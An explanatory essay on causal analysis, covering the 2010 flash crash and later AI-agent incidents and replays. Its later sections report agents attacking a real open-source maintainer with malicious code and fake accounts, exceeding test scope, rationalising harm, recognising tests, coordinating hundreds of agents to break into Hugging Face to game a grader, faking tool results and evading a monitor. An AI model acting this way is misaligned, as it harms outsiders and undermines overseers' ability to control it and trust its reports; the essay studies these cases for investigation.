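Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash with staff from the SEC. They released their findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. All times below are New York time.

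Bad news about European government debt had made the market volatile all day. By 2:30 p.m., the E-mini buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The report did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

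On May 6 the firm sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, using a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly they sold. In the previous 12 months, traders had made only two single-day sales of this size or larger. One was by the same firm, which took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time as well as volume.

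High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheaper futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index. This carried the selling into the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, and the price of the E-mini fell by about 3%.

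Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the rule means selling 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared. The staff report describes this kind of trading near the end of the fall. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

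By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. According to the report, as quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could execute. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to rise.

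Many individual shares kept falling because some firms' programs had stopped trading when prices moved too far. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price by 3:08. The exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) also described the markets as going "into shock" when the big sale began. The two statements are compatible, because a sale can start a crash without being the only thing that made it possible.

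### What the high-frequency traders did

The most detailed study of these traders is by Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for or with the CFTC. They had confidential records showing which of about 15,000 accounts bought and sold in each E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. The staff report drew partly on an early version of their analysis, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

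"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" classifies accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold throughout the day but held little. For example, an account's end-of-day holding could average no more than 5% of its daily trading volume. The paper calls the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. It sorts accounts using only data from the three days before the crash, so an account's conduct on May 6 could not affect its category.

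Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price moved. Their basic equation was:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, and Δy(t) and Δp(t) are the changes in its holdings and in the price since the previous second. The coefficients, including δ and β₀, are estimated from the data, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If δ is negative, a group that holds a lot tends to sell. If β₀ is positive, the group tends to buy while prices are rising and sell while they are falling.

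On ordinary days, δ was negative for both groups. β₀ was positive for high-frequency traders but negative for market makers, as one would expect of traders who buy from people in a hurry to sell. The researchers then let every coefficient differ during the fall. The market makers' pattern changed, but for high-frequency traders only one of the price coefficients changed significantly, and a joint test showed no significant change overall.

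Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could have absorbed the mutual fund group's sale of 75,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500.

An early draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but did make it worse. The later version puts more weight on the fact that these traders did not change their behavior, and it makes no causal claim from its regressions because prices and holdings affect each other. Some readers of the staff report went further. Paul Zubulake, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, thought its most important message was that high-frequency traders "were not responsible".

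The evidence doesn't support that, because a trader who always sells quickly after buying may do little damage when there are many other buyers and a lot when there are few. Even if the traders behaved as usual on May 6, the price might have fallen less if they had acted differently. Their sale of 2,000 contracts came when prices were already falling and few people wanted to buy, so it probably deepened the fall. The order of events does support the first half of the 2011 conclusion, since these traders were net buyers in the early minutes.

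High-frequency traders also tended to trade just before prices moved. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of the sales that executed immediately against a waiting buy order, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts traded before the best available buying price dropped. The pattern on May 6 was similar. Such selling could speed up a fall without making it larger, if slower traders would have used up the same buy orders a moment later.

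### How much the big seller contributed

CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, disputed that the mutual fund group's sale explained the crash. It had a commercial interest in defending its market and a legitimate customer, but it also had good data. According to CME Group (2010), the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. In the last three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. The program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

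Rising volume could help explain the 5% figure. When volume is growing, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume makes up a smaller share of the current minute's. If volume doubles every minute, that share is only 4.5%.

Share of volume is also a poor measure of how hard someone is pushing the price, since two high-frequency traders can sell each other the same contract ten times and add to volume without changing what either holds. It is better to compare the program's sales with the gap between selling and buying by investors who were taking lasting positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts during the fall than the buyers bought. According to the staff report, the program sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45, which is about as large as the whole gap.

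Without the program, long-term buying and selling would have been roughly equal if everyone else had behaved the same way. But others would not have behaved exactly the same. Some buyers may have come only because prices were falling, and other sellers may have sold because they saw the program's effect on prices. The calculation is still good evidence that the sale was large enough to matter.

Kirilenko and colleagues report a different objection from Nanex, a company that sells market data, which argued that the seller never used orders that would execute immediately. If the program only posted offers for buyers to accept, it didn't directly use up the dwindling buy orders. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the seller's trading, found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. Even if Nanex were right, its point would only weaken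 the case against the program, because posted offers can also hold a price down by satisfying buyers who would otherwise have paid more.

It is harder to dismiss CME Group's observation that the price rose after the five-second pause even though the program kept selling. The selling was therefore not enough by itself to make the price fall. Something else had changed, and the most obvious candidate is that more people were willing to buy. This helps explain why the firm's earlier sale, which was just as large but much slower, did not set off a similar crash.

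By the last half-second before the pause, a small amount of selling was enough to move the price sharply. A comment letter to the SEC, apparently from CME Group, reports that the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in that time as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. The last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, as stop orders triggered the sale of about 400 contracts. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, so it can worsen a fall but can't start one.

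### Earlier signs of trouble

The seller's role in the crash depends partly on whether the market was already fragile before 2:32. The economists Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for signs of fragility in order flow, the balance between trades started by buyers and trades started by sellers. A heavy imbalance may mean that one side knows something the other doesn't. Market makers facing such order flow, which researchers call "toxic", risk losing money on every trade and may withdraw.

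Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into equal amounts of volume, called buckets, instead of equal periods of time. For each bucket it takes the difference between volume started by buyers and volume started by sellers, ignoring which is larger. If a bucket contains 10,000 contracts and sellers started 7,000 of the trades, the imbalance is 4,000 contracts, or 40%. VPIN is the average over the last n buckets:

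VPIN = (|S₁ − B₁| + … + |Sₙ − Bₙ|) / nV

where S and B are the volumes started by sellers and buyers, and V is the size of a bucket. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Easley and his co-authors found abnormal levels for hours before the crash.

A high VPIN before the crash would fit the staff report's finding that buy orders had been disappearing since the morning. But it would not show that a crash would have happened anyway, since a market can stay fragile all afternoon without collapsing. The measure is also disputed. Other economists recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked after the crash, and that it tends to rise with trading activity whether or not the order flow is toxic.

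In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) focus on weak links between markets. When a large seller pushes the price down in one market, arbitrageurs normally buy there and sell in another, which in effect connects the seller to buyers in other markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in that one market, and the price there may drop sharply.

Nobody can observe the strength of these links directly, so the researchers measured how far prices for the same thing differed between trading venues. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, describes using a statistical method from quality control that sets off an alert when a measurement moves outside its usual range. The differences became unusually large seconds before the steepest fall, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that fell most. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge,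 a business school's magazine, the shares whose prices diverged between venues first were also the first to crash.

That ordering is more persuasive than a single warning for the whole market, because it compares shares exposed to the same news on the same afternoon. But it does not prove that broken links caused the crashes. If arbitrageurs stopped trading in the shares that looked riskiest, that risk could explain both the misaligned prices and the falls that followed. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive".

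Their account also seems to conflict with the staff report, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares. Both accounts could be right about different minutes. The E-mini had been falling well before the alerts, so the links between the two markets could have carried the early selling into shares, then broken and left sellers with too few buyers.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

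In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors alleged that he used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the market price and move them whenever the price moved, so that they rarely executed. This practice, called spoofing, gives other traders the false impression that someone is about to sell a lot, which may lead them to sell first or stop buying.

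According to the CFTC's complaint, the spoof orders on May 6 were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. The agency's head of enforcement said Sarao was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. His plea did not establish how much he had contributed to the crash.

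Many economists thought he had contributed little to the crash. He canceled his orders at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and removing a fifth or more of the sell orders should, if anything, have helped the price. He had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. Most of his orders never became trades, while the mutual fund group sold about $1.9 billion of contracts in 13 minutes. Researchers who later studied the messages that traders sent to the exchange judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash.

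His defenders can't conclude from the 2:40 cancellation that he had no effect. If his orders had scared off buyers earlier in the afternoon, those buyers might not have returned at once. That would make him a partial cause of the thin market but not of the sudden fall. To test this, a researcher would need to check whether other traders withdrew buy orders soon after he placed his sell orders, and compare the days when he spoofed with similar days when he didn't. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have done so because their data covered only executed orders, and an investigator with only trade records would have missed him.

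### Separating triggers, amplifiers and conditions

Unlike a trigger, an amplifier responds to a fall that has begun. A condition makes the market more vulnerable beforehand, and is often present on many days when nothing goes wrong.

The most useful evidence is therefore about timing, reactions to price and comparable days. Investigators can assess the role of the big sale by checking whether prices were already collapsing before 2:32, and the staff report describes a market that was weak but not collapsing. They can assess the role of high-frequency traders by checking whether those traders sold before the price fell or in response, and the role of thin buying by checking whether similar sales did less damage when more people wanted to buy.

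| Factor | Likely role | Would the crash have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news and few buy orders | Condition | Probably not on the same scale |
| Sale of 75,000 contracts | Trigger | Probably not that afternoon |
| Selling by volume alone | Part of the trigger, then an amplifier | Probably not, if the sale had taken hours |
| High-frequency traders' resale | Amplifier | Probably, but with a smaller fall |
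| Stop orders | Amplifier | Yes, but the last few points of the fall would have been smaller |
| Broken links between markets | Amplifier, or a symptom | Unclear |
| Sarao's spoofing | At most a condition | Probably |

The answers are uncertain because nobody can rerun the afternoon. Researchers do not have the trading programs' rules, and even if they did, they could not reproduce the decisions of the people who traded by hand. They can build a simulated market and remove one kind of trader at a time, but the result depends on the rules they give the remaining traders. Programs that learn from data would make this harder, because removing one program would change the prices the others learn from, and they might no longer trade as they did that day.

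Some changes are also hard to separate. Without high-frequency traders in the market that day, nobody would have resold those 2,000 contracts, but the mutual fund group would also have had no buyer for the first 3,300, and the crash might have started sooner. The table entry uses a narrower baseline, in which the same traders are present but hold their purchases for a few more minutes.

The five-second pause comes closer to an experiment. It stopped all E-mini trading, including the reselling and the stop orders, and the price then recovered while the mutual fund group was still selling. That suggests reactions to the fall had been causing much of the decline by then. This is only one case, though, and buyers might have returned at that price without a pause.

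INSEAD Knowledge mentions a flash crash in 2013 that followed a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account. No large seller triggered that crash. If sudden collapses follow such different triggers, fast electronic markets probably share some weakness, although this is little evidence of how much that weakness contributed to the 2010 crash.

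### Three explanations that can all be true

People have blamed the algorithm, the trader and the structure of the market. All three explanations can pass the but-for test at once, because each involves a different hypothetical change.

It is true that the algorithm caused the crash if the alternative is the same sale by a more cautious program, and true that the trader caused it if the alternative is no sale that afternoon or a slower method of selling. The firm's previous sale makes the more cautious program a realistic comparison. Someone at the firm decided to sell and picked the program, so the two claims partly describe the same event. In May 2010 Waddell & Reed offered a defense that is relevant to blame but not to causation. According to CNNMoney, the firm said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

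Testing the claim that market structure caused the crash requires a specific alternative for comparison, such as a market in which every exchange pauses together. The exchanges did not do this on May 6. CME Group reports that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but that orders moved to other venues where there may have been fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low more than a minute later. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed.

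Market structure was a more direct cause of Accenture's one-cent trade than the big sale was. Market makers who had to quote a price but did not want to trade often posted "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at a penny. These quotes were harmless until all the better offers disappeared. If the exchanges had banned them, Accenture's shares might still have fallen a long way, but nobody could have sold them to a stub quote for a cent. Without the big sale, though, the shares would probably not have been in trouble that afternoon.

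As at Knight, the but-for test does not measure each cause's share of the harm. Suppose the price falls 1% for every 7,000 contracts that sellers offer beyond what buyers want. A fast sale that leaves 35,000 contracts without buyers then lowers the price by 5%. If the market had been twice as deep, the price would have fallen 2.5%. If the program had sold slowly enough that the number of contracts waiting for buyers peaked at 7,000, it would have fallen 1%. Without the sale, it would not have fallen. A deeper market would therefore have reduced the fall by 2.5 percentage points, a slower program by 4 and canceling the sale by 5. These reductions add up to 11.5 points, more than twice the 5-point fall.

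## When AI agents act on their own: replaying the run with one thing changed

An AI agent is a model that chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike Knight's router, it may act differently each time it runs in the same situation. The model picks its words partly at random, and one different choice early on can change what its tools return and how the run ends. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs.

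Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Investigators had no such record for Knight's router or MCAS. However, the written reasoning may leave out what produced the action, or justify a choice the model had already made. When several agents share the work, investigators also have to work out which of them made a difference.

### How a replay works

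In a replay, an investigator runs the agent again from a recorded point with one condition changed. Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out old records, and the agent deletes files the company still needs. The investigator suspects that the instruction was too vague. She restores the model version, settings, tools and history of earlier steps that the agent had just before the deletion. From there she runs it 100 times with the original instruction, then 100 times with one that lists the files to delete. The agent deletes needed files in 30 of the runs with the original instruction and 12 of the runs with the list.

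The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 29 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If she had done only 10 runs of each kind and seen 3 deletions in one set and 1 in the other, the difference would have been 20 points, but the interval would have run from about −14 to 54 points, and she could have concluded almost nothing.

She needs the unchanged runs because the original run, which she is studying only because it went wrong, is a poor comparison. If she had tried the clearer instruction once and seen no deletion, she would have learned very little, since 70 of the 100 unchanged runs also had no deletion.

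Her result supports the claim that the vague wording made this model more likely to delete needed files in this situation. It does not prove that the wording caused the deletion the company complained about, because the agent sometimes deleted needed files under the clear instruction too. It is also only weak evidence about other models, or about the same model with a different task.

### Replaying the AISI attack

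In the most serious AISI run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which leaves one among the 79 runs with other models, so the choice of model clearly mattered.

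Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run for AISI. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software running the agent periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system, with no internet access, invented realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

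The edits consisted of up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was not an authorized target, that an attack would have consequences for real people, and that the maintainer's account had turned up only through a coincidental keyword match. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, meaning that it either prepared or attempted a harmful action. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

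The drop from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 66 to 96 percentage points. The lack of any earlier drop is weaker evidence that the clarifications had no effect, because a model with a 90% chance of attacking would still attack in all 25 replays about 7% of the time. The clarifications may have had a small effect that the study had too few replays to detect.

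The last edit also changed more than one thing. It repeated that the people were real and out of scope, ordered the model not to attack them, and told it to reverse what it had already done. The order not to attack probably made the difference, since the earlier clarifications had already given the facts, but a replay with that order alone would test this better. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that operators would usually put limits like these in the instructions rather than in a summary.

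All of these replays began after Mythos 5 had started targeting the maintainer, so they show how hard the attack was to stop, not why it began. In AISI's original runs, which started from the beginning of the task, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions about 21% of the time. Restarting the agent earlier would better explain its choice of target, but would require many more runs because most would never reach the attack.

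### Whether the stated reason was the real one

In the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. This suggests that the model attacked because it mistakenly thought they weren't real. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

The researchers tested this by stopping at the same point and asking the model directly. Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it answered, more often than not, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behavior stayed the same, so whatever produced those answers was not controlling what it did during the task. AISI suggests that Anthropic's safety training had carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but the institute did not have the training records to check.

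Another experiment repeated the questions after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5, a different Anthropic model, then reviewed what the agent had seen. It found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in 1. The agent's stated belief usually grew stronger without supporting evidence, which fits the idea that its reasoning was following its actions.

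Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real, and all of them were for the maintainer being simulated. In the most common one, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such files.

Models other than Mythos 5 showed the mismatch too. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. But the result depends on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior. An investigator who interviews a model after an incident should therefore ask in several ways and should not treat any answer as a confession.

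Sometimes the model states no reason that could be tested. Models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. Stated reasoning can also mislead software that monitors for bad behavior. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

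### Newer models that notice the test

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios with different targets to find out whether the attack was a fluke. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
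|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

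Two models may have the same rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have tried. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may show that training can remove the behavior, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. AISI's caution seems right, because both changed at once and the experiment cannot separate them. Making the scenarios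 steadily more realistic could help separate them by showing whether the newer models' attack rates rise as their suspicions fall.

Awareness that the scenario is simulated can also raise the rate. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked people it would have left alone on a real network. AISI therefore excluded it from the main analysis of the replayed incident.

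### Training, instructions, permissions and test design

Some causes can be identified without replaying the run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, without which they could not have reached anyone outside the test. It had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI accepted that its choices had enabled the behavior "to some degree". Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. By Halpern and Hitchcock's normality standard, providing it might have looked like a background condition in July but would stand out as a cause today.

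The instructions are harder to assess. AISI's standing instructions told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed, and to try different methods and tools. The list of forbidden targets named parts of the test network but no outside people, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. The replays showed that a direct prohibition added later had a large effect, but not how many agents would have stayed within bounds if it had been there from the start, or if AISI had dropped the encouragement to persist.

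Four earlier incidents involving Claude models had a different mix of causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into other people's systems. The testers themselves had supplied the false belief. The natural replay is to tell the model the truth from the start. If the attack rate then dropped sharply, much of the cause would lie in the setup. The drop may not be large for every model, since Mythos 5 persisted in the AISI replays.

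Training is the hardest factor for outsiders to test. They can put another model in the same situation, as AISI did, but two models differ in ability, training data and much else. AISI suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was bad, but admits that its evidence is indirect. Only the developer could test this directly, by training two copies of the model, one without the suspected rewards, and running both from the same starting point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants investigations to establish whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

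### Seven hundred agents and one break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, over which California has since sued OpenAI, involved far more agents. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of them a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

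A few agents stand out, but it is hard to show that any one of them was necessary. One agent started the main message board, but others had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so communication would probably have spread without that agent. A second agent organized much of the later work, and while active it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR's investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this second agent. But it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

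The best candidate for an individual cause is the agent that first showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Participation among the agents on the board then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. But hundreds of similar agents were sharing ideas and looking for information about the test, so another might have made the same discovery a day later.

Conditions that all the agents shared explain more. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. The agents also thought an automated grader would read their records and reject any answer they had reached improperly, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They had worked out the answers within hours and could have submitted them for full marks. Instead they spent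 days trying to get around the supposed check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the check worked. If they had known it didn't exist, most of them would have had little reason to join in.

The 700 agents were mostly copies of one model, reading the same messages and reacting to one another, so they are not 700 independent observations of how that model behaves. To test whether impossible tasks caused the break-in, a researcher would have to run whole groups of agents with and without such tasks, and count each group as one observation, however many agents it contained. Removing a single agent from a recorded group raises the same problem as removing one trader from the flash crash, because the others would soon be responding to different messages.

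METR's investigators could not run even a small replay of the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators worked instead from about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. They looked for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

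At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had faked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skillful one would have been harder to notice. Knight's investigators did not face this difficulty, because an old router had no goals that could lead it to tamper with its own logs.

### Finding the responsible agent automatically

People cannot read records on this scale, so researchers have tried to make AI do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test that selects the earliest mistake when several pass.

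The best method picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Finding the step is harder partly because there are many more steps than agents and a mistake may do no visible damage until much later. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The definition also has limits, because a later agent may have had a good chance to catch the mistake, and a group like OpenAI's may have no single step whose correction would have changed the outcome.

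METR used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to investigate a real incident in 2026. Sol agents read most of the records, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of records. When they searched for faked tool results, they overlooked those of the agent that had started the message board. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its accounts did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

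Another conflict was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. An investigator can reduce this risk by using a model from another company, and by inserting known errors into a sample of the records and counting how many the model finds.

Even finding out that an incident has happened can depend on automated searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations and identified three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That makes it less likely that Anthropic missed a large incident, although it relied on its own model to judge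 its models' behavior.

### What investigators need to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds: system factors, such as the model's training data; contextual factors, such as malicious text the agent reads; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding what a user wanted. They argue that to tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public incident reports usually lack the most useful material, such as the chain of thought, because it is sensitive.

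AISI and Anthropic handled this by letting a few researchers at each organization see the full records, while a larger group saw redacted versions. METR had the raw reasoning from OpenAI but could publish only thirty excerpts word for word. Its records also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them and check them against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Restarts of the agents' computers had sometimes erased records of some of the activity. Two days before the main message board appeared, OpenAI had also made a security repair that replaced the shared system agents were misusing and deleted the messages earlier agents had left there.

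A replay needs the model itself as well as a complete log. Companies often update and retire models, and a successor with a similar name may behave very differently, as Mythos 5.1 did from Mythos 5. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model from use and still keep a secure copy for investigators, along with its settings and the software that ran it. Encrypting the OpenAI model may have left this possible.

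The outside world is harder to preserve. Websites change, and letting Mythos 5 attack the same maintainer again would be irresponsible. Investigators therefore have to simulate the surroundings, and they should first check whether the unchanged replay reproduces the original behavior. AISI's replay did for Mythos 5, although the researchers had already replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary, so their starting point differed slightly from the real one. A replay can also reproduce the behavior for the wrong reason, if the model attacks because it recognizes the simulation. Only 9% of the replays showed Mythos 5 considering that its tool results might be simulated, so this probably doesn't explain most of its attacks.

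## Using changed odds as evidence of cause

AISI could replay the attack on the maintainer because it had a record of what the agent did and to whom. Many harms leave no such record. Suppose the hospitals in a region adopt an AI system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and deaths among waiting patients rise from 200 a year to 300. The patients were already ill, so no doctor can tell from one patient's file whether she would have survived under the old system. Statisticians can still estimate how much the system changed the odds of dying, and courts have decades of experience with such evidence from lawsuits over drugs and chemicals.

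### Excess deaths

If the hospitals see the same number of similar patients in both years, the relative risk, or RR, is 300 divided by 200, which is 1.5. The attributable fraction gives the excess deaths as a share of all the deaths that occurred with the system in use:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Here that is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, because the 300 deaths are 100 more than usual. If nothing distinguishes one death from another, each has a one in three chance of being due to the system. A statistician could therefore be nearly certain that the system killed about 100 people, but still think it unlikely that the system killed any particular one of the 300.

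Counts this large rarely differ by 100 by chance, but something else may have changed between the two years, such as the severity of the flu season. Comparing hospitals that adopted the system with hospitals that didn't, in the same year, would account for the flu. The comparison would still be misleading if the most crowded hospitals adopted the system first. Crowding would then be what statisticians call a confounder, because it would raise both a hospital's chance of using the system and its patients' chance of dying.

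### The doubling rule

The attributable fraction exceeds 50%, the usual threshold in civil courts, when RR exceeds 2. Some US courts have therefore held that if a substance more than doubles the risk of a disease, a jury may find that it caused a particular claimant's disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, explains that this rule comes from courts and legal commentators. Epidemiologists' methods address only general causation.

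At an RR of 1.5, all 300 families would lose under this rule, and the company that supplied the system would pay nothing for the 100 additional deaths. If deaths had risen to 420, the RR would be 2.1 and all 420 families could win, although about 200 patients would have died anyway. Judge Richard Posner has argued for damages in proportion to the probability of causation, which would give each of the 300 families a third of full compensation. According to Green and colleagues, no court had adopted such a rule for toxic substances by 2011.

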